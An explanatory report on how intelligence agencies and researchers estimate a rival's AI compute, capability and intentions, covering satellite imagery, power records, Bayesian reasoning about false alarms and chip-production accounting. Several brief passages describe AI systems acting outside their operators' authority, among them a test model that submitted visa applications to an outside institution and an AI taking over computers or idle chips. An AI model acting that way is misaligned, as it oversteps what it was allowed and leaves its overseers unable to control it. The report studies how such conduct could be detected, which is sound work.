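# Estimating an AI's growing capabilities through intelligence gathering, and how far such estimates can be trusted

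## What an intelligence estimate of an AI has to establish

An intelligence estimate is a judgement about something hidden or still to come, given with a probability and a level of confidence. Governments have long made such estimates of foreign armies, missiles and bomb programmes, and now make them of artificial intelligence (AI). So do AI companies that watch their competitors and researchers who work from public records. They usually try to establish how big a rival's AI programme is, what its systems can do, and what its owners want from it. Officials have recently begun asking similar questions about AI systems that act outside the authority of the people who run them.

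If an agency hears that a rival's AI is growing quickly, that could mean several things. The rival may have bought more chips. Its newest model may solve problems that the previous one couldn't, or the rival may be running thousands of copies of an old model at once. It may also be that nothing technical has changed, and the rival's leaders have decided to use their existing AI for a new purpose. These are separate claims, and proof of one is weak evidence for the others.

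*Compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips, or the total calculation that a developer uses to train or run a model. *Training* produces the model. Over weeks or months, the developer's chips adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs fit a large body of data. *Running* a model means using it after training to answer requests from people or programs. Many chips can do either job. An *agent* is a running AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. Any number of agents can run on copies of one model.

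### Resources, capability, subordinate systems and intentions

Resources are the chips, electricity and money behind an AI. They are the easiest of the four quantities to observe because they take up space and leave paperwork, but the public evidence is often vague. In November 2026 Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told CNN that China appeared to have had access to advanced American chips despite export controls. According to Cybernews' *US intel chief says Americans should be “proud” China gained access*, he pointed to the facts alleged in an indictment and did not identify the chip models, the quantity, the recipients or the route. An estimate of resources depends almost entirely on the quantity, and his statement is consistent with either a few crates of chips or several warehouses of them.

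Capability is what the AI can do, and the number of chips a developer has predicts it only loosely. Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, described Chinese designs that get more out of each chip. Some models activate only a subset of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a large model takes about as much computation to run as a much smaller one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built a version of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the rest, that needs less computation, and its competitor Z.ai adopted it. An analyst who assumes that each chip yields only as much capability as it did last year will underestimate such developers. An analyst can just as easily overestimate a developer whose chips sit idle, serve paying customers, or are split among a dozen small projects that never produce one strong model. Compute still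 matters, because a rival with more chips can use the same designs once they are public and will then get more from them.

Subordinate systems are the agents and other systems that work under a lead AI's direction. Their number depends mostly on how much compute the operator gives them, so the lead AI's skill is a poor guide to it. Suppose one chip can run five agents. An operator with 20,000 chips could then run 100,000 agents, or 1,000 if it sets aside one per cent of the chips for them. Testing the model would not show which case holds, because the model is the same in both. A count of agents also does not establish their combined output, since a thousand agents that duplicate one another's work may achieve little more than ten.

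Intentions are what the people in charge plan to do with their AI systems. A hundred thousand agents might be answering customers' emails or searching software for security flaws, and for a good while the search looks the same whether the operator plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Even the broad direction of a national programme can be in dispute. In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) published a report on whether, and to what degree, China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) rather than useful but less capable systems that it can spread through its economy. Chip counts do not settle that question, because both policies need a great many chips. Intentions can also change within hours, whereas a data centre takes months or years to build.

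### A rival's programme, and an AI outside its operator's authority

The people who know about a rival's AI programme have reasons to hide what they know. In the extreme case, the programme is a covert project, meaning that its owners conceal its existence, size or purpose. An intelligence agency observes the programme from outside, usually from another country. But a large programme needs buildings, power, suppliers and staff, and these change slowly enough for the agency to keep track of them.

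An AI that acts outside its operator's authority poses a different problem. The operator, the company or agency that runs the AI, holds the best evidence in its own records and may want to help, but it may not have noticed anything or may prefer to keep quiet. Counting the operator's chips does not show what resources the AI has, because the AI may be able to use only a few of them or may have gained access to computers elsewhere. Its capability is easier to estimate in this case, since the operator can test another copy of the same model, but the number of agents is harder to estimate because it can change within minutes.

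Analysts also need to be careful when they attribute intentions to an AI. It has no budget or ministry to study, so they have to infer its goals from a record of its actions, and a badly written instruction can produce the same actions as a stable aim. For example, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before a new White House task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The model's actions reached an institution outside the company, but that does not establish what goal the applications served. It is also weak evidence of high capability, since filling in forms is not hard.

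The two targets can be difficult to tell apart. If investigators trace an intrusion to a rival's data centre, it could be the work of the rival's government or of an AI that the rival no longer controls, and the network traffic might look identical from outside. A government that would retaliate against an attack the rival had ordered might instead want to call the rival's government if the AI was out of its control.

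### From a report to a probability

Agencies sort their collection by how they obtain the material:

- Imagery comes from satellites and aircraft, and shows buildings, construction and cooling equipment.
- Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic emissions.
- Human sources are people with access who pass on what they know, from recruited spies to careless employees.
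- Open sources are whatever anyone may lawfully read, such as company filings, research papers and job advertisements.
- Technical testing means running a model and measuring what it does, which requires access to the model.

Each kind of evidence helps estimate some of the four quantities but not others. A satellite image can help analysts estimate an AI's resources, but it is of little use for judging the AI's intentions. Test results are evidence of capability, but they don't show how many copies of the AI are running.

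Any of these sources can lead to a false alarm, where an agency reports a threat that does not exist, or a missed detection, where it fails to report one that does. An agency can miss fewer threats by reporting on weaker signs, but it will then raise more false alarms. How much harm those false alarms do depends on what its government does with the reports. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, a false alarm could end in an attack on an ordinary data centre.

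The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Suppose ten of 1,000 large computing sites hide a covert project. An indicator, perhaps heavy guarding combined with an odd pattern of power use, is present at nine of those ten and at 5 per cent of the innocent sites, or about 50. An analyst who flags every site with the indicator will flag about 59 and be right about nine. Roughly five in six of the flags are false alarms, even though the indicator catches 90 per cent of the covert projects.

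Bayes' rule does the same calculation for a single site. It uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *prior odds* are the odds before the evidence arrives and the *posterior odds* are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false; here it is 90 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 18. So:

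posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (10/990) × 18 ≈ 0.18, or a probability of about 15 per cent.

A second indicator of the same strength would raise the odds to about 3.3, a probability of about 77 per cent, if it were independent of the first. Indicators can easily fail this condition. Clayton's statement about the chips, for example, rested on an indictment. An analyst who already had the indictment should barely change the estimate on hearing it repeated, even by the Director of National Intelligence. Multiplying by a second likelihood ratio would count the same evidence twice.

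Analysts often neglect the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. A sharp photograph of an enormous new data centre is very probable if a state is secretly building the world's strongest AI, but almost as probable if a cloud company is expanding. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the photograph should change the estimate little, although it may look like the most solid evidence in the file.

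Probability is also different from confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how far it relies on one source or assumption. Two analysts can both put a claim at 60 per cent when one has purchase records, test results and several unconnected sources, and the other has a single informant. If a new report shows that the informant lied, the second analyst's figure might drop to 20 per cent, while the first's would barely shift. An official who is given only the probability cannot judge whether it is worth waiting for more evidence. "High confidence" without a number is also not enough, since an analyst can be highly confident that something has an even chance.

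### Who makes such estimates

The most prominent public example is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified survey that American intelligence agencies produce for Congress. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. This is a thin estimate of an AI programme. The two pages about AI mention China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, but give no figures for any of these resources. They give only a rank for capability, and China would be the "most capable competitor" whether it were three months behind the United States or three years. They don't give the number of agents Chinese developers run, or attach a probability or confidence level to the claim about China's aim.

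The same document is more exact about other subjects. It puts al-Qa'ida's membership at "probably" between 15,000 and 28,000, and it projects that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The agencies also offer policymakers further information in a classified setting, so they may well hold unpublished figures for Chinese AI, but outsiders have no public number to check.

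Dawn quoted the 2025 assessment as stating that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 text states the same aim without the qualifier. Analysts may have become more certain, or an editor may have wanted a plainer sentence, and the public texts are consistent with either explanation. Omissions are equally hard to interpret. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, pointed out that the new edition has a dedicated section on technology for the first time but does not mention AI in disinformation. Dawn reported that the 2025 edition included a judgement that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate personas. It would be rash to conclude from this omission that the agencies have changed their view.

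The 2026 assessment also mentions AI outside human control, more as a warning than as an estimate. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, summarised the assessment for senators on 18 March and said it was critical that humans stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She did not say how likely such machines were or what signs would reveal one.

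A new body may fill some of that gap. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton said the force would have 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the force met and adopted its charter, which puts the deadline at about 12 February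 2027. At that meeting it also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

The force is mainly a policy body, and its most direct contribution to intelligence may be a reporting system. As Stan described it, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the force's leaders, is to build a channel for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This would help most with an AI acting outside its operator's authority, because the operator holds the records. It would do little to reveal a foreign programme, and it depends on companies noticing incidents and admitting to them. The force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Their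 first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, but the charter proposes to examine whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The press had reported no findings from the force by November 2026. The only later official step to emerge came on 5 November, when the Department of Justice announced its own task force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's duties, which include coordinating investigations that involve AI and serving as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may therefore become a regular source for estimates of foreign AI, as they already were for Clayton's remark about chips. An indictment is useful evidence of the shipments that investigators caught, but it doesn't directly measure the ones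 they missed.

Less is public about other governments' estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, tests advanced models, and this testing is the part of the British effort that outsiders can most easily see. American accounts of Chinese collection deal mainly with theft. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. A thief who takes a company's research plans in order to copy them also learns how advanced the company is. Clayton told CNBC in October that Russia, Iran and North Korea had significant technical capabilities in AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The AI pages of the March assessment name only China.

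Clayton made that remark while discussing a recording device that an OpenAI employee had allegedly hidden in a company conference room. He cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but he did not claim that a state was behind it, and neither have prosecutors. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports the defence lawyer's point that his client is charged with illegal recording, not with acting as a foreign agent or stealing trade secrets. Someone working for a competitor would be about as likely to hide a recorder as someone working for a government, so the device alone barely changes the odds between the two.

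## Satellite images and power use

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. At the largest AI data centres, the cooling equipment stands outdoors in long rows, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Analysts can measure the equipment, work out how much power the computers draw, and from that estimate the number of chips.

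Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses this method for a public directory of AI data centres. Intelligence agencies probably have sharper images, but they don't publish their methods or errors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formulas and some error ranges, so outsiders can check how much each step adds to the uncertainty.

### From an image to a number of chips

Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a database or a social media post, and then use satellite images to find its exact location. For instance, they first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. Once they knew the county, they looked for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site in Indiana that they had already identified. Finding a site without such a tip is much harder, and Epoch's results are poor evidence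 of how often such a search would succeed.

Three features in combination distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, adds that a huge building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. An analyst needs images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or finer to identify most of these features, and finer than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on some chillers. The patterns also vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, a substation may be indoors because of the heat, so an analyst looking for an open yard of transformers could miss a real data centre.

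Epoch next estimates the capacity of the cooling equipment, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of several hundred cooling products. The model relates a unit's capacity to its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site lists a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

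Most sites offer no such check. According to the manufacturers' specifications, true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors Epoch has found in practice are smaller. In two cases it obtained the real capacity, and its estimates were almost exact. In others it compared the model's results with a different figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, and they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch also tuned the model on this reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning. The model is therefore probably a little less accurate than this range suggests, and the error could be larger for an unfamiliar design in another country.

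Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can distort a power estimate more than measuring the equipment badly. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, but the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Epoch caught the error because the figure was far too high for a building of that size. It might have missed an error that only doubled a 60 MW estimate. The model doesn't work at all for some sites. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips.

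From cooling capacity Epoch infers *IT power*, the electricity that the computers draw without cooling and other overheads:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Epoch estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a figure of 100 MW means roughly 71 to 140 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside that range. The Omaha example shows why this step needs its own error range. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the directory entry for the site, lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, well under half the capacity of the seven towers. Spare towers or a margin for hot weather might explain the gap. The permit confirmed only how much heat the towers could remove, which doesn't establish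 how much power the computers were drawing.

Analysts must also distinguish IT power from the power of the whole facility, which is the figure that companies and utilities often announce. Epoch assumes that a facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power at the big cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. Mistaking an announced facility figure for IT power would therefore, on its own, overstate the number of chips by 20 to 40 per cent.

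Epoch compares several sources where it can. It has six for the power use of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including company reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Air-quality permits also help because they list the backup generators and their capacity, but at the largest new sites the generators increasingly cover only part of the load.

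The remaining steps lead from power to chips, and then to a common unit:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ operations per second of one H100

The two overheads cover the other parts of the server and the rest of the computing equipment. Compute in *H100-equivalents* is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same throughput. Epoch measures throughput by the theoretical peak for 8-bit arithmetic, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, because it believes most frontier training runs now use that format.

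Companies occasionally disclose which chips they use. More often, Epoch infers the type from estimates of which chips each company owned one quarter before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own chips. The error ranges above apply only to cooling and power, and the guess about chips can't be checked from the photograph.

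The assumed chip can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power. An H100 draws 700 watts, and if the two overheads together multiply that by 1.74, a figure Epoch uses for many servers, the site holds about 82,000 of them. Now suppose the operator instead bought a hypothetical newer chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 2.5 times the work of an H100. The site would hold only about 57,000 of these, but they would amount to about 144,000 H100-equivalents. If the power figure could also be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from about 59,000 to about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

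### Sites with similar power and different compute

Epoch's directory has real cases of this. The figures for Meta's site come from Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*. The last column shows compute divided by power.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 151,000 | about 1,140 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 |
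| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | about 2,290 |

Google's Omaha site draws 78 per cent more power than Meta's Eagle Mountain site but has only 32 per cent more compute, because Omaha's first two buildings opened in 2024 with older chips. An analyst who used Eagle Mountain's ratio of compute to power to estimate Omaha's compute would overestimate it by about a third. The same ratio would give only half the compute that Epoch projects for 2028.

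Epoch gives every building at Omaha the same 79 MW, but credits the first with 40,000 H100-equivalents and the second with 48,000. The third, which Epoch estimates began operating at the end of June 2026, adds 111,000. The fourth and fifth are due in January and July 2028 and would add about 304,000 and 401,000. The fifth building would therefore have ten times the compute of the first on the same power, entirely because Epoch expects Google to have better chips by then.

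In May 2026 the sites of the last two buildings were cleared land. Epoch inferred that both would be built because there was room for them, and it dated the fourth by assuming that work would begin that month and take as long as it had on the third. These assumptions are sensible for a company that wants to open its data centres on time, but they make the 904,000 figure mostly a forecast about Google's plans and products, with very little measurement in it.

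Images are more reliable for tracking construction and operation. Epoch works out when roofs, generators and cooling towers were installed by comparing photographs taken months apart. It concluded that two buildings at Eagle Mountain were running because there were cars at the entrances and many of the cooling fans had left coloured streaks in the image, a sign of motion. FAS compared company announcements with images of two sites, Khazna's data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies. An agency that relied on a rival's press releases would repeat their errors about timing.

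The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The FAS study counters that images can still verify construction independently and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's results fit both positions, because its power estimates are good enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, but its chip estimates depend heavily on information from other sources.

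### How much of the world's compute analysts have located

Epoch's directory covered 13 large American sites at launch. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, a share that Epoch rounded to 15 per cent. Epoch had not yet catalogued the other 85 per cent, much of which presumably sat in commercial data centres whose owners were not hiding anything. Readers could easily mistake the 15 per cent for the share that is hidden, especially under a headline like that of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, although the article itself correctly described it as the part on Epoch's map.

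By August 2026, Epoch AI's directory, *AI Data Centers*, had grown to 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia. Epoch estimated that it covered 46 per cent of deployed AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because the compute at the listed sites and the world total are both estimates.

Even the current figure is a weak guide to covert projects. Epoch looks mainly for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that many data centres under 100 MW could add up to significant compute. A site can be missing from the directory because it is secret or old, or because Epoch has not yet added it. An agency that wants to know whether a rival has a covert project should instead estimate the chance that a search would have found one if it existed.

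### Why detection weakens below about 10 megawatts

That chance depends on the size of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well each detection method would work as facilities get smaller. They studied this for international agreements to limit AI, under which inspectors would need to find undeclared chips, but an agency watching a rival without an agreement faces the same physical limits. Their argument depends on cooling, which looks less distinctive as a site shrinks.

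| Compute | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers: 43% of very large US commercial buildings, 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | Packaged units: 43% of US commercial buildings |

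Ten thousand H100s need a building of about 2,000 square metres. The "very large" buildings in the table are those above roughly 18,500 square metres, so an array of cooling towers beside a building a ninth of that size is unusual and worth examining more closely. A site using a tenth of the power would have chillers instead, because cooling towers aren't economical below 5 to 10 MW, and those chillers could be mistaken for a hospital's. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

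The number of places to check also grows as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The second range excludes other buildings that draw similar power, and the United States alone has millions of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite one relevant experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies satellite images as showing a data centre or not. They report that in its test, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was apparently a university's computing cluster.

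This is thin support for a precise limit. The results don't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the classifier starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many larger sites it found. If it found five out of five, its true detection rate could be as low as 55 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence), while fifty out of fifty would put the rate above 94 per cent. They don't give a false-alarm rate either, so readers can't tell how likely a flag from the classifier is to be correct. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

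Other tests of automated search are less encouraging. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compared how well several large models trained on satellite images recognise types of infrastructure. It left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the model's output. For data centres, the best model had an F1 score of 0.51, against 0.29 for a baseline that used random features. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real sites that a classifier finds with the share of flagged sites that are real. A person with sharp images and permits should do much better, but people cannot inspect a whole country this way. A large search would probably need an automated first pass.

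The limit also lets more compute escape notice with each generation of chips, because cooling equipment shows only how much heat a site produces, and newer chips do more computation for the same heat. Equating 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW assumes that each uses about one kilowatt. At the average compute per megawatt that Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio for the fifth building alone, it would hold about 50,000.

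All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the owner is, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They get a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster from the number of chips with no known owner.

### What a flag is worth

In a search of a whole country, hidden data centres may be much rarer than the covert projects in the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 sites were real and about 15 per cent of the flags were right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that only two of 1,000 sites are hidden data centres, and that the classifier still detects 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

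- Expected true detections: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- Expected false alarms: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9
- Flagged sites in all: about 52
- Share of flagged sites that are real: 1.8 ÷ 51.7, or about 3.5 per cent

Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection. Even a classifier that caught every real site would raise the share of flags that are real to only about 4 per cent. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.18 per cent.

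Searches for other objects have the same problem. *Monitoring Spatial Sustainable Development* (2020) describes a program that looked for solar panels in 10,000 aerial images from western Germany. It flagged 2,419 images, of which 142 (about 6 per cent) contained panels, and missed 67 images that did.

The false-alarm rate in that test varied greatly by place. In and around Düren the program flagged about 4 per cent of the images without panels. In Bonn, which is much more densely built, it flagged 41 per cent, probably because windows and other grid-like structures resemble panels from above. Data centres are much bigger than solar panels, so these percentages don't apply to them. But a classifier tested on American business parks will probably have a different false-alarm rate in Chinese industrial cities, and that rate will be hard to measure without a list of what is really there.

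The usual remedy is to use the first search as a filter and examine the flagged sites by other means. A second, independent indicator of the same strength would cut the 52 sites to about four, of which roughly 39 per cent would be real. But both indicators would have to flag a hidden site for it to be found, so the chance of finding one would fall from 90 to 81 per cent.

### Power records and heat

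Electricity records are a second indicator. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, whereas a data centre's load tends to be high and flat around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers have the same profile: smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some as large as 500 MW. A flat 10 MW load would stand out in a utility's records, but it would not identify the customer as an AI developer.

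Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and images as independent. That seems too generous for false alarms. A chemical plant that draws heavy power day and night also needs heavy cooling, so a site wrongly flagged from images is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged from power records too. The share of real sites among those that pass both tests would then be lower than 39 per cent.

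The utility also has to hand over its records, which is plausible under a treaty but unlikely between rivals. If a site generates its own electricity, the utility may have no record of that electricity.

Satellites can take thermal images of a site without permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that infrared satellites could pick out working data centres because these stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released one of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and says it clearly shows which parts were active and which were dormant. That would be an improvement on counting parked cars, but the claim comes from the vendor. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, so the image also shows that a computing site can give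 off a lot of heat without running any AI.

### Underground and underwater sites

An underground data centre would hide its computers from cameras, so analysts would have to rely on vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten say these signals can help confirm a suspicion but are not useful for searching, because the sensors have to be near the site. They expect the signals to weaken if the owner tries to suppress them. The site may be easier to find while it is being built, and agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, according to Scher and Thiergart.

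*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) makes a similar assessment for the seabed. Underwater data centres exist, but they are small. Microsoft ran a 240 kW one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and later gave up the project. Highlander, a Chinese company, operates commercial ones. Its newest, near Shanghai, was drawing 2.3 MW in May 2026 and is not fully submerged. By comparison, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW.

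Teague and his co-authors found that power and cooling would be manageable at that scale, but repairs would be the main obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. To fix many faults in such clusters, someone has to unplug a cable or clean a connector. The operator of a seabed cluster would have to install many spare links or keep sending ships to make repairs.

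Once the site was running, it would be hard to find. Optical and radar satellites could not detect the submerged equipment. In most open coastal waters, the site's heat would probably change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C, so thermal satellites would help only where the water was shallow or calm. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the microphones would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

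Analysts could detect the installation of a seabed site. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. These are commercial vessels, so they carry tracking transponders. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues therefore think that analysts would be much more likely to notice such a site during construction or maintenance than in operation, unless the owner finished the work before anybody was watching. They also judge the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Satellite images are weakest for those two kinds of site, which makes the finding about the seabed less reassuring.

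Several of these proposals depend on someone eventually inspecting the sites in person. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think images would help find hidden data centres, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Under an agreement that allows inspections, inspectors might need a few busy months to check 50 false alarms. A government with no right to inspect has to decide without that check what to do about a site that is probably not a hidden data centre.

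### Who uses the chips, for what, and how well

An analyst could count the chips in a building perfectly and still be unsure who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for any particular data centre is often secret. Epoch names Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as only a "speculative" user. Adding up the sites a developer owns can therefore badly underestimate the compute it uses if it rents from others, or badly overestimate it if it rents chips out.

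The purpose of the computing is even harder to establish. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. At an AI data centre, moving fans and warm chillers could mean that the chips are training a new model, serving an old one to paying customers, or running many agents. Images also help little with detecting an AI that acts outside its operator's authority. It would run on chips in buildings that analysts may already have mapped, and those buildings would look much the same unless the AI started using many idle chips.

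The last gap is between chips' theoretical peak performance, which H100-equivalents measure, and their actual performance. No developer reaches the peak. Suppose two developers each have 151,000 H100-equivalents, as Epoch estimates for Eagle Mountain, and one runs its chips at 40 per cent of their peak and the other at 20 per cent. The first gets twice as much computation, but Epoch's method would give both the same figure.

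## Chip production, trade and ownership records

An analyst who cannot find a hidden data centre may still be able to estimate an upper limit on its size. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so the analyst can estimate how much compute they have produced and subtract the amount that belongs to known owners. In principle, the remainder is the most compute that a hidden data centre could contain.

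Koopmanschap and Barten did this calculation with Epoch's estimates of chip sales and ownership:

| | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Remainder | 4.5 |
| Part of the remainder attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Part attributed to all other owners | 3.36 |

They call these units chips, but the figures must be H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 alone, which is more than 1.12 million. Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy US export controls, and each counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

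Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the traced compute, or about 14.3 million. It estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave owns about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000, bringing the total for all seven companies to 15.7 million.

Chip companies don't publish their customer lists, so Epoch relies mainly on financial data. It estimates Nvidia's output from its revenue and average prices. Nvidia has said that about half its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. The evidence is better for CoreWeave, which disclosed its chip count for 2024 but only its power capacity for 2025. Epoch inferred the number of new chips from the added megawatts. At typical rental prices, Epoch's estimate implied revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

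The count is feasible because production depends on few suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of how large and complex it would have to be.

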